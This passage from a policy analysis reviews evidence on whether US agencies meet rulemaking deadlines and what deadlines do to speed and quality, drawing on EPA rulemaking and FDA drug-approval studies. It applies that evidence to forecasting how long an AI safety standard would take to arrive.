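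Wu quotes data from Gersen and O'Connell in which agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for significant rules. The standard errors are 17 and 49 days, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two averages.

The latest estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons is 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons double about three and a half times during a delay of 386 days and more than four and a half times during a delay of 508 days. If Congress gave an agency 18 months to write a significant AI rule and the agency missed the deadline by the average 508 days, the rule would arrive nearly three years after the statute, and time horizons would have doubled nine or ten times.

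The EPA took longer still under the Clean Air Act. Its late actions came an average of 24 months after the deadline for general air quality, 25 months for toxic pollutants and 15 months for acid rain. GAO's breakdown of the delays makes it possible to work out how the 338 dated actions progressed:

| Time after the deadline | Share of the 338 actions complete |
|---|---|
| On the date or before | 11% |
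| Within 12 months | 33% |
| Within 24 months | 59% |
| Within 36 months | 75% |
| By April 2005, however late | 87% |

The median case was between one and two years late. The EPA may have finished some of the remaining actions soon after April 2005, so the shares for the early years could be slightly too low.

Averages like Gersen and O'Connell's have the opposite problem. They leave out the worst cases, because a delay has no final length until the agency finishes the rule. In 2005 the EPA still had not issued 15 rules on fumes from consumer and commercial products such as spray paints and cleaning solvents, and the earliest rule had been due in March 1999. Wu cites a case in which the EPA was more than 20 years late and still had not met the deadline.

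### What predicts lateness

Bertelli and Doherty study late rules from the perspective of agency managers, who have more tasks than they can finish and must decide what to do first. In their account, that choice is limited by whether a rule is politically feasible at the time and whether the agency has the capacity to write it. They tested this idea on every rule with a statutory deadline in the Unified Agenda from 1995 to 2012, and concluded that researchers should treat the timing of rules more as a management problem than as a legal or political one. Anyone quoting their estimates should use the corrected article, because *Public Administration Review* retracted the first version in 2019 after publishing the wrong manuscript, according to *Erratum to: Setting the Regulatory Agenda*.

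The EPA's record under the Clean Air Act fits the argument about capacity. EPA officials told GAO that they had not written the 15 consumer product rules because they had moved staff to the standards for toxic pollutants, which also had deadlines. Work on those standards received 18 to 19% of the EPA's clean air budget between 2000 and 2003 but only 12% in 2005, and the EPA ranked it below work on smog. Officials also blamed the time they spent defending earlier rules in court, and long negotiations with outside groups. In one early case, talks between companies, a labour union and environmental groups helped make a rule ten months late.

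Political conditions also seem to matter. Atherley found that agencies met more of their deadlines in the second terms of Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama than in their first terms. The evidence is weak because it covers only three presidents, and Obama's first term coincided with the large number of rules from the health and finance laws.

White House review can also make an agency miss its deadline, even if its staff work quickly. *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014) describes food safety rules that the FDA sent to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which was supposed to finish its review within 120 days. The office kept the rules for a year, then let them proceed after removing some testing and monitoring requirements. The FDA proposed them in January 2013, exactly a year after the statutory deadline.

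The number of deadlines alone is a poor predictor of how often agencies meet them. Agencies had slightly more deadlines in 2000 than in 2011, yet met twice the share in 2000. The difficulty of the work probably matters more. The EPA did best where it regulated one industry, and significant rules run later than others. A first safety standard for advanced AI would be significant, technically new and politically contested, and few agencies have many people who could write it. Most of these factors suggest the rule would be late.

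### Why agencies meet more court-ordered deadlines

Agencies met nearly 80% of the court-ordered deadlines in Atherley's data. Atherley thinks agencies treat a judge's deadline as more urgent than one set by Congress, and suggests making statutory deadlines easier to enforce in court.

Part of the gap between compliance with statutory and court-ordered deadlines comes from which agencies get sued. More than 500 of the roughly 600 court-ordered deadlines applied to the EPA and the Interior Department. Among the busiest agencies, these two also met their statutory deadlines most often. The gap is still large at the EPA, which met 64.5% of its statutory deadlines and nearly 90% of its court-ordered ones, a difference of about 25 percentage points, compared with about 33 for all agencies. This pattern does not hold at every agency. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which manages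 fisheries and protects marine species, met only 46% of its 26 court-ordered deadlines.

The dates are also easier to meet because agencies often help choose them. In 1993 a labour union and Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to limit workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic compound in some dyes and anti-rust coatings. OSHA agreed to start a rule but made little progress. A lawsuit failed in 1997, but a second succeeded in 2002. The court gave the two sides 60 days to agree on a timetable, and they settled on a proposal by October 2004 and a final rule by February 2006. OSHA met both dates. The court got OSHA to act after nine years, but OSHA had more than three years to write the rule, on a schedule it had accepted. In the food safety case, the judge likewise ordered the FDA to propose new deadlines that it would meet.

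A court-ordered deadline can also fall so long after the statutory one that meeting it is a modest achievement. The EPA was supposed to regulate toxic emissions from small sources, such as dry cleaners, by November 2000. By April 2006 it had finished only 16 of the 70 categories, and a court order gave it until June 2009 to finish the rest. Meeting that date would have raised the success rate for court-ordered deadlines, even though the EPA would have finished more than eight years after the statutory deadline.

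Agencies can also satisfy a court with less than a finished rule. Congress told the EPA to regulate toxic emissions from cars and fuels by 1995. The agency missed that deadline, and a court-ordered settlement then required the regulation by 2001. The EPA issued a first rule in 2001 and promised in it a second, final rule in 2004, but did not propose the second rule until February 2006.

Court orders may also distort an agency's priorities. Senior EPA officials told GAO that outside groups largely set the agenda for toxic pollutants by suing whenever the agency missed a deadline. The 80% figure is useful for forecasting whether an agency will meet a judge's deadline for an AI rule. It does not mean that agencies would meet 80% of Congress's deadlines if courts enforced them more strictly, because those deadlines are usually shorter and agencies have less say in them.

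### What the counts leave out

A mandate that an agency ignores may never reach the Unified Agenda, so any study that uses the Agenda would miss it. Yackee and Yackee (2016) instead started with the statutes, linking 40 years of federal laws to the rules that agencies wrote under them. Agencies issued binding rules in response to only a minority of the laws that authorised them to regulate. Many of these laws permit agencies to act without requiring it, so the finding does not measure disobedience, but it suggests that counting only late rules understates how much regulation never happens.

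A missed deadline may also reflect Congress's scheduling more than the agency's performance. An article in Washington Monthly argues that most deadlines are unrealistic and criticises reporters for judging agencies by how many they miss. Atherley's figures support the point about unrealistic deadlines. Agencies typically need 500 to 600 days to turn a proposed rule into a final one, not counting the time spent writing the proposal, yet Congress often demands the final rule within two years of the statute.

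Sometimes the statute itself is hard to carry out. The 2015 transport law requires a tyre pressure monitor that a driver cannot reset in a way that stops it from detecting a badly underinflated tyre. The same section requires that owners be able to reset it when they rotate their tyres or fit a different size. NHTSA was still working out how to satisfy both requirements at the end of 2024. Whether the statute or the agency caused a delay matters when assigning blame, but it matters less for keeping pace with AI, because the models improve during the delay either way.

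The counts also give every task the same weight. GAO counted a published report as one action, and it counted the EPA's review of all the state plans for one air quality standard the same way, although that review might involve dozens of plans. Reports to Congress are generally easier to finish than rules, as NHTSA's record shows, so a rate that mixes them will tend to overstate the chance that an agency finishes a rule.

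### A base rate for forecasting

About 20% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a US agency would meet a statutory deadline for a first safety standard for advanced AI. Atherley's 47% is a starting point for statutory deadlines in general, but it is probably too high for this case. Public Citizen found that agencies met 22% of the deadlines it examined for 2011, and Atherley's rate for that year was below 35%. Agencies were then carrying out large new laws on complicated subjects, as they would be under a major AI statute. A plausible range is 5% to 45%. The lower end reflects the EPA's record on toxic pollutants and NHTSA's on its 22 rules, and the upper end is close to the 46% that Atherley found for deadlines that directly ordered an agency to act.

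The EPA's record gives the most detail on what happens after a missed deadline. About a third of its actions were complete a year after the deadline and about 60% after two years, while a quarter were still unfinished after three. These figures come from one agency with a very heavy workload, so an agency with a single AI rule to write might finish sooner, though one building its expertise from nothing might take longer.

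The estimate for a particular statute should be higher if the agency may issue an interim final rule or has already published a proposal, and lower if the statute orders many rules at once or the agency must first invent a way to measure what it is regulating. Once a court has set the date, about 80% is a reasonable starting estimate, although the rates for individual agency offices ranged from 46% to 94%. Governments have set too few AI deadlines so far to give a reliable rate for AI alone.

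## Rules with and without deadlines compared: speed and quality of analysis

An agency that misses a statutory deadline may still finish its rule sooner than it would have without one, so researchers have compared rules with and without deadlines. By the most complete averages, agencies finished significant rules about three weeks sooner when they had a deadline, a small gain when AI time horizons double in under four months. Rules with deadlines also seem to have poorer economic analysis, but in the main study that difference came from the kinds of rules that tend to have deadlines.

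### How much time a deadline saves

The most widely used figures come from a 2008 article by Gersen and O'Connell, which uses Unified Agenda data from April 1983 to October 2003. *Does OIRA Review Improve the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2011) cites the article as finding that significant rules took an average of 427 days with a deadline and 528 days without one. The often quoted saving of about 100 days comes from these averages.

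Gersen and O'Connell later extended their data to the fall of 2008 and measured the time from a proposed rule to the final one. All rules that agencies both proposed and finished between 1983 and 2008 took an average of 453 days. Before 1995, the Agenda did not consistently record which rules were significant, so the separate averages for significant and other rules start in that year. The figures combine statutory and court-ordered deadlines. The last column of the table gives the time saved in doublings of the AI time horizon, at 3.6 months (about 110 days) each.

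| Rules compared | Days with a deadline | Days without | Days saved | Doublings saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules, 1983–2008 | 437.3 | 454.5 | 17 | 0.2 |
| Significant rules, 1995–2008 | 487.3 | 508 | 21 | 0.2 |
| Other rules, 1995–2008 | 310.8 | 395.1 | 84 | 0.8 |
| Significant rules, 2008 article | 427 | 528 | 101 | 0.9 |

In the later data, the time saved on significant rules with a deadline is only a fifth of what it was in the 2008 article. The average duration rose by 60 days for rules with a deadline and fell by 20 days for rules without one. Some of the rise may come from slow rules that agencies had not finished when the earlier data ended. Rulemaking also appears to have been generally quicker under President George W. Bush, which could explain the fall. The two calculations may differ in other ways, such as which rules they count. Whatever the reasons, a result that changes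 this much is a weak basis for predicting the effect of a new deadline.

The 101-day figure is best used to describe what the 2008 article found. A first safety standard for advanced AI would be a significant rule, and the 21-day figure is a better guide for it because it covers more years. That figure implies that time horizons would grow about 22-fold between proposal and final rule if there were a deadline, and about 25-fold if there were not. The 84-day figure suits smaller rules, such as a technical update to an existing standard, for which a deadline could save most of one doubling period.

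These figures exclude the work an agency does before it publishes a proposal, which can take longer than everything after it. In a study of the Interior Department, the median time from a statute to the first proposed rule was about 19 months. This early stage includes White House review. In 2007, agencies published economically significant proposals an average of 71 days after the White House received them, with a range of 6 to 292 days. If deadlines mainly push agencies to start work earlier, averages measured from the proposal would miss most of the benefit.

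### Why the averages mislead

Gersen and O'Connell found that Congress tends to set deadlines for more important actions, which usually take longer. The later averages give a rough idea of how strong this tendency is. Significant rules took 503 days on average, 487 with a deadline and 508 without, which implies that somewhat more than a fifth of them had a deadline. The same calculation gives about 12% for other rules.

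Separating significant rules from the rest removes only part of this problem, because some significant rules are much harder than others. Legislators have little reason to set a deadline for a rule they expect an agency to write promptly. Suppose a deadline cut the time an agency needed to finish a contested rule from 700 days to 600. That rule would still make deadlines look slow beside an average of 508 days without one.

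Both deadlines and faster rulemaking are more common under one-party government, as in the data from *A Race for the Regs*, so some of the speed attributed to deadlines may come from political agreement.

The two agencies with the most deadlines work at very different speeds. In the data that McLaughlin and Ellig cite, the EPA had 1,342 deadlines and the Commerce Department had 962, far more than any other agency. From 1995 to 2008, the EPA took 517 days on average to finalize a proposed rule. Commerce took 175, the shortest time of any cabinet department, while Labor took 599 and Justice 642. Commerce's many quick rules may therefore account for part of the 84 days saved on less important rules, even if deadlines had no effect.

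Which agency writes a rule could matter much more than whether the rule has a deadline. The gap in rulemaking time between Commerce and Justice is more than 20 times the 21 days saved on significant rules with deadlines. But the two agencies write different kinds of rules, so Congress could not expect to save a year simply by assigning an AI standard to Commerce.

Like the averages for lateness, these averages leave out rules that agencies never finish. If a deadline makes an agency complete a difficult rule it would otherwise have shelved, that slow rule raises the average completion time for rules with deadlines. A similar rule shelved for lack of a deadline affects neither average. Researchers therefore also need to know whether deadlines make agencies more likely to finish rules.

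### Whether the rule appears at all

In *From Legislation to Regulation*, Yackee and Yackee identified 390 laws from 1947 to 1987 that gave new power to make rules to the Interior Department, whose duties include managing federal land and wildlife. Agencies must name the law that authorises each rule, so Yackee and Yackee could check whether each law was cited in a final rule that the department had proposed by 1990. Only 27 of the laws contained a deadline, all from 1967 or later.

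They then estimated how a deadline changed the chance of at least one final rule, allowing for factors such as the law's importance and wording, the decade and the agency's workload. In one version of the analysis, the predicted chance was 39% without a deadline and 60% with one. The odds of a rule (the chance that it appears divided by the chance that it does not) were 2.44 times as high with a deadline.

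With only 27 such laws, the estimate is very imprecise. It is significant only at the 10% level, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.85, a slight reduction in the odds, to about 7. The effect was not significant even at that level in the version with the fewest controls, and the odds were 3.74 times as high in the version with the most, which covered only 218 laws. The estimates all point the same way, but they are consistent with anything from no effect to a very large one.

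The wording of the law mattered about as much as a deadline. The predicted chance of a rule was about 37% when Congress said the department "may" regulate and 56% when it said "shall", and the statistical evidence for this effect was stronger. Because Yackee and Yackee included wording and deadlines in the same analysis, the apparent effect of deadlines is not simply the effect of the stronger wording that usually comes with them. They did not check whether a rule did what Congress wanted. They also counted a law as producing a rule if the department used any part of it, even a part without a deadline.

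In *Handmaidens of the legislature?*, Haeder and Yackee (2022) measured how long the same department took to publish its first draft rule under each of 348 laws. The department published a draft within a year under almost half of the laws that required a rule, but within two years under fewer than 20% of the laws that only permitted one. Under the permissive laws, timing depended on the department's workload, its resources and statutory deadlines, but not on whether one party controlled the government. The two studies cover the same department over similar periods, so they are not independent evidence.

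If deadlines have a similar effect on AI rules, raising the chance of a final rule from 39% to 60% would be a large benefit and would matter more than the three weeks saved. A late rule leaves regulators several doublings behind, but they fall further behind every month if no rule is ever issued. A bill that uses "shall" and also sets a date would probably do better than one that does only one of these. But an AI standard would probably attract more attention than most of the department's rules, so the chance of a rule without a deadline might already be higher than 39%.

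### Skipping public comment

Agencies can also meet a deadline by skipping public comment before the rule takes effect. Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with deadlines are more likely to be interim final rules. McLaughlin and Ellig report that Gersen and O'Connell also found that significant rules with deadlines have fewer comment periods.

Interim final rules may save much more time than the averages suggest. Gersen and O'Connell's later figures start when an agency publishes a proposal, so they exclude rules issued without one. For a significant rule that goes through public comment, a deadline saves about 21 days out of 508. An agency that issues an interim final rule skips the period between proposal and final rule, which lasts longer than four doublings of the AI time horizon. The real saving is smaller, because staff would still have to do some of the work normally done in that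 period, but it could easily exceed one doubling.

To issue a rule without proposing it first, an agency usually has to claim "good cause", which means that the normal procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reviewed 116 major interim final rules and 12 direct final rules from January 2013 to January 2025. A direct final rule takes effect without a proposal unless someone objects. Agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the interim final rules. In 2020 and 2021 they used these faster procedures for 55 rules in response to COVID-19, but in other years they issued two to 10 major rules a year without a proposal. GAO's examples of good cause are natural disasters and public health emergencies, so the figures don't measure how often agencies skip the proposal because of a deadline.

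The public can usually still comment after an interim final rule takes effect. Agencies asked for comments on 99% of the interim final rules that GAO reviewed and received some on 94%. In an earlier review, published in 2012, they had asked for comments on only 63% of major rules issued without a proposal. Comments at this stage have less influence, because companies are already following the rule and the agency has to reopen a finished text to change it. The loss could be serious for AI, because the usual comment period is one of the few times an agency hears from all the developers and their critics before it commits itself.

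Interim final rules may also have weaker analysis. Agencies reported economic effects for 66% of the rules that GAO reviewed, and less often for those on COVID-19. McLaughlin and Ellig also describe a study by Jamie Belcore and Jerry Ellig that compared the Department of Homeland Security's largest rules from its first five years. The interim final rules had much poorer economic analysis than the rules that had gone through public comment. All of those interim rules had either a deadline or an instruction from Congress to act quickly, so the study cannot separate the effect of haste from the effect of skipping comment. The department was also new, as a dedicated AI regulator would be, so some of the weakness may have come from inexperience.

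### The quality of economic analysis

When US agencies expect a proposed rule to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, they must estimate its costs and benefits and compare it with alternatives. The White House reviews this analysis. McLaughlin and Ellig scored the analysis for 45 rules that agencies proposed in 2008, almost all the rules of that size that year. Each analysis could earn up to five points on each of 12 questions, such as whether a reader could verify the data, how well the agency compared alternatives, and whether it had used the analysis in its decision. The average score was 27 out of 60, and the highest was 43.

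The 12 rules with statutory deadlines scored an average of 22.1, compared with 29.2 for the other 33. The White House also reviewed the rules with deadlines for less time, 38 days compared with 62. The difference in scores is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in review times is significant only at the 10% level. On their own, these differences look like good evidence that deadlines harm analysis.

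Nine of the 12 rules with deadlines, however, were transfer rules, which set out how the government spends or collects money. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, issues new rules every year on what Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals and doctors. Agencies rarely do a full economic analysis of these rules. Former White House officials told McLaughlin and Ellig that budget analysts do most of the review and mainly check the effect on federal spending. The other rules were prescriptive, meaning that they told people or companies what to do. The scores that McLaughlin and Ellig published for each rule make it possible to compare deadlines within each type:

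| Type of rule | Average score with a deadline | Average score without |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | 34.7 (3 rules) | 32.2 (27 rules) |
| Transfer | 17.9 (9 rules) | 15.8 (6 rules) |
| All | 22.1 (12 rules) | 29.2 (33 rules) |

Within each type, the rules with deadlines scored slightly higher. They scored lower overall only because most of them were transfer rules, which score poorly with or without a deadline.

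A regression gives the same result. McLaughlin and Ellig estimated in an earlier working paper, *Does Haste Make Waste in Regulatory Analysis?* (2010), that a statutory deadline lowered the score by 7.6 points. Once they accounted for transfer rules, the estimate became a gain of 0.8 points, which is well within chance. The estimate is consistent with anything from a loss of about four points to a gain of about six. An AI safety standard would be prescriptive, and only three prescriptive rules in the sample had deadlines, covering car fuel economy, railway tank cars and emergency refuges in coal mines. The study therefore gives no good reason to expect a deadline to harm the analysis behind an AI rule, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

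The working paper has better evidence of harm from another kind of time limit, the end of a presidency. In May 2008 the White House told agencies to propose by June 1 any rule they wanted to finish before President Bush left office. Proposals that finished White House review after that date scored about five points lower, roughly a fifth of the average score, after controlling for transfer rules and the length of the review. Because the White House did not review these rules for less time, the likelier explanation is rushed or careless work inside the agencies. Haste may not be the only cause, since departing officials have less to fear from criticism and may push through rules they favour even if the analysis is weak.

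### Court dates and the time for review

Court-ordered deadlines are usually harder to miss than statutory ones, so any effect of haste should be stronger under court orders. *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, which Porat wrote as a master's student in public policy, compares the two using 72 of the EPA's economically significant final rules from 1995 to 2011, 47 with court-ordered deadlines and 25 with statutory ones. Using one agency and one class of rule avoids some of the problems with government-wide averages.

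| Average for each rule | Court-ordered deadline | Statutory deadline |
|---|---|---|
| White House review of the final rule | 30 days | 53 days |
| Length of the published rule | 71 pages | 89 pages |
| Time from proposal to final rule | 506 days | 814 days |

Only the 23-day difference in White House review was statistically significant. The 308-day difference in total time is long enough for the AI time horizon to double nearly three times, but a few very slow rules strongly influenced the statutory average, which has a standard error of 161 days. If the difference is real, court orders speed up rules far more than statutory deadlines do. But a court normally sets a date after the agency has missed one, and by then the staff may have done much of the work.

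Porat treats longer reviews and longer documents as signs of more thorough work. This is questionable, because a rule can go unread for weeks during a review, and a long text may only reflect a complicated subject. Arthur Fraas, who worked in the White House review office for decades, recalled that rules with court-ordered deadlines tended to be more complicated than others, and that reviewers short of time could look at only a few of the biggest issues.

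Better evidence on time and quality comes from Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall, who scored the EPA's economic analyses over about a decade. As Porat describes their 2011 study, scores were higher when the agency had more time to prepare a rule and when the White House had more time to review it, but Porat does not say how much higher. Transfer rules probably do not explain the result, because the EPA mostly tells companies what to do. But agencies probably spend more time, and do more careful work, on rules with large stakes, so time and quality could rise together even if extra time does not improve the analysis.

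McLaughlin and Ellig found weaker support for longer review. In the simplest version of their regression, each extra day of White House review was associated with 0.044 more points out of 60. At that rate, another 110 days, the time it takes the AI time horizon to double, would add about five points. The relationship disappeared once they controlled for transfer rules. Even five points would be a small gain for that much delay when an agency's subject is changing so fast.

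Setting several deadlines for the same date may also shorten the review of each rule. In *The Consequences of Midnight Regulations and Other Surges in Regulatory Activity* (2011), McLaughlin found that each additional economically significant rule that agencies sent to the White House cut the average review of all rules by about two thirds of a day. If an AI statute called for 15 such rules on the same date, reviews would be about ten days shorter on average, including those of unrelated rules that arrived at the same time. Spreading out the deadlines would avoid some of this reduction.

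### What a link between haste and thin analysis can support

The score for an economic analysis does not measure whether the rule works. McLaughlin and Ellig think rules with poor analysis are probably worse, and their working paper gives a good reason. Many low-scoring analyses did not consider any alternatives, so the agency had little basis for thinking it had chosen the best approach. They also point out that testing this would require studying what the rules achieved after agencies adopted them, since an analysis written beforehand contains only predictions. Neither their two studies nor Porat's did this.

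The studies also treat all deadlines alike, whether a rule is due in six months or four years, so the averages could hide serious harm from very short deadlines among many harmless longer ones. Case studies suggest that this happens. McLaughlin and Ellig cite examples, collected by Alden Abbott, of agencies working to a deadline that went without useful data or made decisions before they had finished assessing the risks. A deadline that falls before an essential study ends is likely to do harm, whatever the average effect of deadlines. For an AI standard, the essential study might be a trial of whether a proposed safety test works.

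The evidence is good enough for a legislature to expect that, if it sets a deadline, the rule will get less White House review and the agency will be more likely to skip public comment before the rule takes effect. It is too weak to justify rejecting a deadline on the grounds that the analysis would suffer. Evidence about AI models goes out of date quickly, so extra time is most useful for questions whose answers will last, such as which harms to measure and who should run the tests.

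A stronger test of the effects of haste would compare many similar decisions made under the same time limit and track their outcomes. This is rarely possible with rulemaking because each rule is different, but it is possible much more often at agencies that decide large numbers of individual applications.

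## Decisions made against a clock: drug approvals and patents

The FDA receives 100 to 150 applications for new drugs a year (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*). It has a time limit for reviewing each one, and doctors and patients report problems with approved drugs for years afterwards. Researchers can therefore compare the safety of drugs approved just before a deadline with that of drugs approved at other times. Most of these comparisons link approval near a deadline with more safety problems, though FDA economists dispute the best-known result. The evidence applies fairly closely to a government that has to approve each AI model before release, and much less closely to an agency writing a general standard.

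### A legal limit and a negotiated goal

In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a drug application or offer the applicant a hearing within 180 days of filing. A year later the acting head of the agency's new drugs division promised to decide well-supported applications in far less time. By 1992 the FDA's reviews averaged more than 29 months, nearly five times the limit, according to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process*, a 2026 letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the present system.

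The 180-day limit is still law, and the FDA still exceeds it. *FDA Drug Review Timeline Transparency*, a policy statement from HHS, the department that oversees the FDA, covers 48 new drugs approved in 2019. The FDA took more than 180 days to review 38 of them and about 274 days on average. Some of the 38 longer reviews were probably lawful, because the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, which sets the limit, lets the agency and the applicant agree on a longer period. HHS also generally counted from the day a company submitted its application, while the legal period starts at filing, which can be 60 days later.

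FDA managers work to a different target, which comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies pay fees under the act towards the cost of reviews, and Congress renews the arrangement every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry and puts them in a letter to Congress. In the current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the agency commits to approve or refuse 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority drugs treat a condition with no satisfactory therapy or improve significantly on existing drugs.

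The standard goal was originally 12 months and fell to ten in 1997. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the clock now starts 60 days after submission, so companies wait up to 12 months, or eight for a priority drug. The Chamber of Commerce gives the same figures as median approval times.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that the FDA feared losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed the goals. In 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the agency spent on reviewing new drugs. They also paid for more reviewers, and the staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The faster reviews therefore came from both a deadline and a larger budget, and the averages do not show how much each contributed. The law already set a 180-day limit in the two decades before 1992. Carpenter and colleagues write that the FDA faced no time constraints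 in that period, which is legally wrong but describes the agency's behaviour fairly well.

### Approvals jump in the deadline month

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated a pending drug's chance of approval in each month of its review, adjusting for staff numbers and for which of the 50 largest companies had applied.

Once the six-month goal existed, priority drugs were much more likely to win approval in the sixth month than in the months around it. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month while the goal was twelve months, and moved to the tenth month once the goal became ten months. Neither month stood out before 1992. This shift is strong evidence that the goal caused the peak, since the drugs themselves are unlikely to have changed on the same schedule.

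The size of the jump is less certain. Carpenter and colleagues describe an eightfold increase for priority drugs between the fourth and sixth months. But in their table, each month's ratio before the clock was introduced is the inverse of its ratio afterward, so the ratios probably compare the same month in the two periods. If so, a priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about 17 times as likely to win approval that month as it would have been before the clock existed.

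The table also has smaller peaks three months after the goal, in month nine for priority drugs and month 13 for standard drugs on the ten-month clock. The FDA can add three months when a company submits major new information during a review, so these peaks probably come from drugs on an extended clock. Reviewers seem to treat the new date much like the original one.

### The dispute over safety

The argument about safety began in March 2008, when Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published an earlier study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. Among drugs approved near a deadline, 14% had such a problem, compared with 3% of other drugs.

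Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation at the FDA, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and called the deadlines "guidelines". Another senior official had told managers earlier that year they could miss a deadline if necessary, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The study covered drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, before managers had that permission.

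The FDA also found errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures, which Carpenter published that July. The rate was 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the other 226. Carpenter admitted his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many as well. The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold.

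These percentages represent about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others, so a few errors can change the result a lot. If four of the 13 were mistakes, the rate near the deadline would fall to about 10%, still twice the rate for other drugs.

In a fuller analysis published in 2012, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006, comparing those approved in the deadline month or the month before it with the rest. They adjusted for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, how many drugs already treated the same disease, the company's experience and the year. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from their published estimates and standard errors.

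| Event after approval | Drugs approved in the last two months, compared with others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs approved since 1996) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling one form of the drug | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

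Carpenter and colleagues mistakenly describe their result for black-box warnings as a probability. It is an odds ratio, which is close to a ratio of probabilities when an event is rare. If 5% of other drugs receive a new warning, odds 3.3 times as high imply that about 15% of near-deadline drugs do, roughly three times the probability. If 20% of other drugs did, the same odds ratio would imply about 45%, a little over twice the probability. Withdrawals are so rare that the estimate for them suggests little more than the direction of the effect.

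Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, then reanalysed the data in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that Carpenter and colleagues left out obvious alternative explanations and that their data still contained clear errors. After correcting the data and adding more controls, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". This weakens the original result, but one would expect the same finding if the effect were real and moderate, because so few drugs had serious problems. Both teams had a stake in the result, since the economists worked for the agency whose decisions were in question and Carpenter's team was defending its own earlier work.

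The best independent support for this argument comes from a study led by Nicholas Downing, whose abstract appears in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Downing's team followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and counted withdrawals, black-box warnings and safety announcements. According to a BMJ summary, 52 of the drugs were approved within 60 days of a deadline. These drugs had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95% range 1.2 to 3.1). Drugs that went through accelerated approval, a faster route based on earlier evidence, had them at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs.

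### Which objections stand

The complaint about errors in the data was justified, but correcting the 2008 figures only weakened the link. The small numbers remain a problem in every version.

A harder objection is that drugs approved near a deadline may be riskier to begin with. An application that raises difficult questions takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the last weeks before the deadline, and the same questions may later turn into safety problems. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching near-deadline drugs with similar ones, and none of their checks gave a significant result in the opposite direction. But they could only match on what they could measure, such as the disease and the drug's priority status. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, the drugs approved after the deadline should have the worst record, since they took longest. The main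 comparison cannot show whether they do, because it groups early and late approvals together.

The sample also contains only approved drugs, but the FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a refusal just before the deadline often sends the work back to the company and does little damage to the agency's reputation. If deadlines also lead reviewers to refuse doubtful drugs more often, their total effect on safety is better than near-deadline approvals alone suggest.

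Other evidence also suggests that hurried reviewers do worse work. In a 2003 survey by the department's inspector general, FDA staff said they had too little time to debate applications and rushed at the end of a review to finish drug labels, which contain the warnings doctors rely on. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA was less likely to consult its outside advisers on drugs with a deadline than on earlier drugs without one. Consultation fell further for drugs in the last two months before the deadline, but that drop was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

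The link is more likely real than not, though probably smaller than the 2012 odds ratios imply. Early estimates from small samples tend to be too large, and Downing's estimate, based on more events, was smaller.

Even a firm link would not show that drugs became less safe overall, or that the deadlines did more harm than good, since patients also got useful drugs sooner. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 act later received a new black-box warning or were withdrawn, up from 21.2 before it. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant change in the rate of black-box warnings. Nardinelli, one of the FDA economists behind the reanalysis, also co-wrote that study. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the deadlines, because the FDA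 gained staff and money at the same time.

### Surges without a legal deadline

Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern around dates that are not statutory deadlines. They collected 3,312 US approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of the US approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also surged in the last ten days of each month and before major holidays. The US surge before Thanksgiving did not appear in other countries, and the surge before Lunar New Year appeared only in the Asian ones.

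Formal deadlines cannot easily explain why drug approvals cluster in December. Standard reviews have targets of about 300 days in the United States, 210 in the EU and 360 in Japan, so their due dates would not all fall in December. Annual reporting does not easily explain the pattern at the FDA either, because the agency's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think officials are finishing pending work before a natural break.

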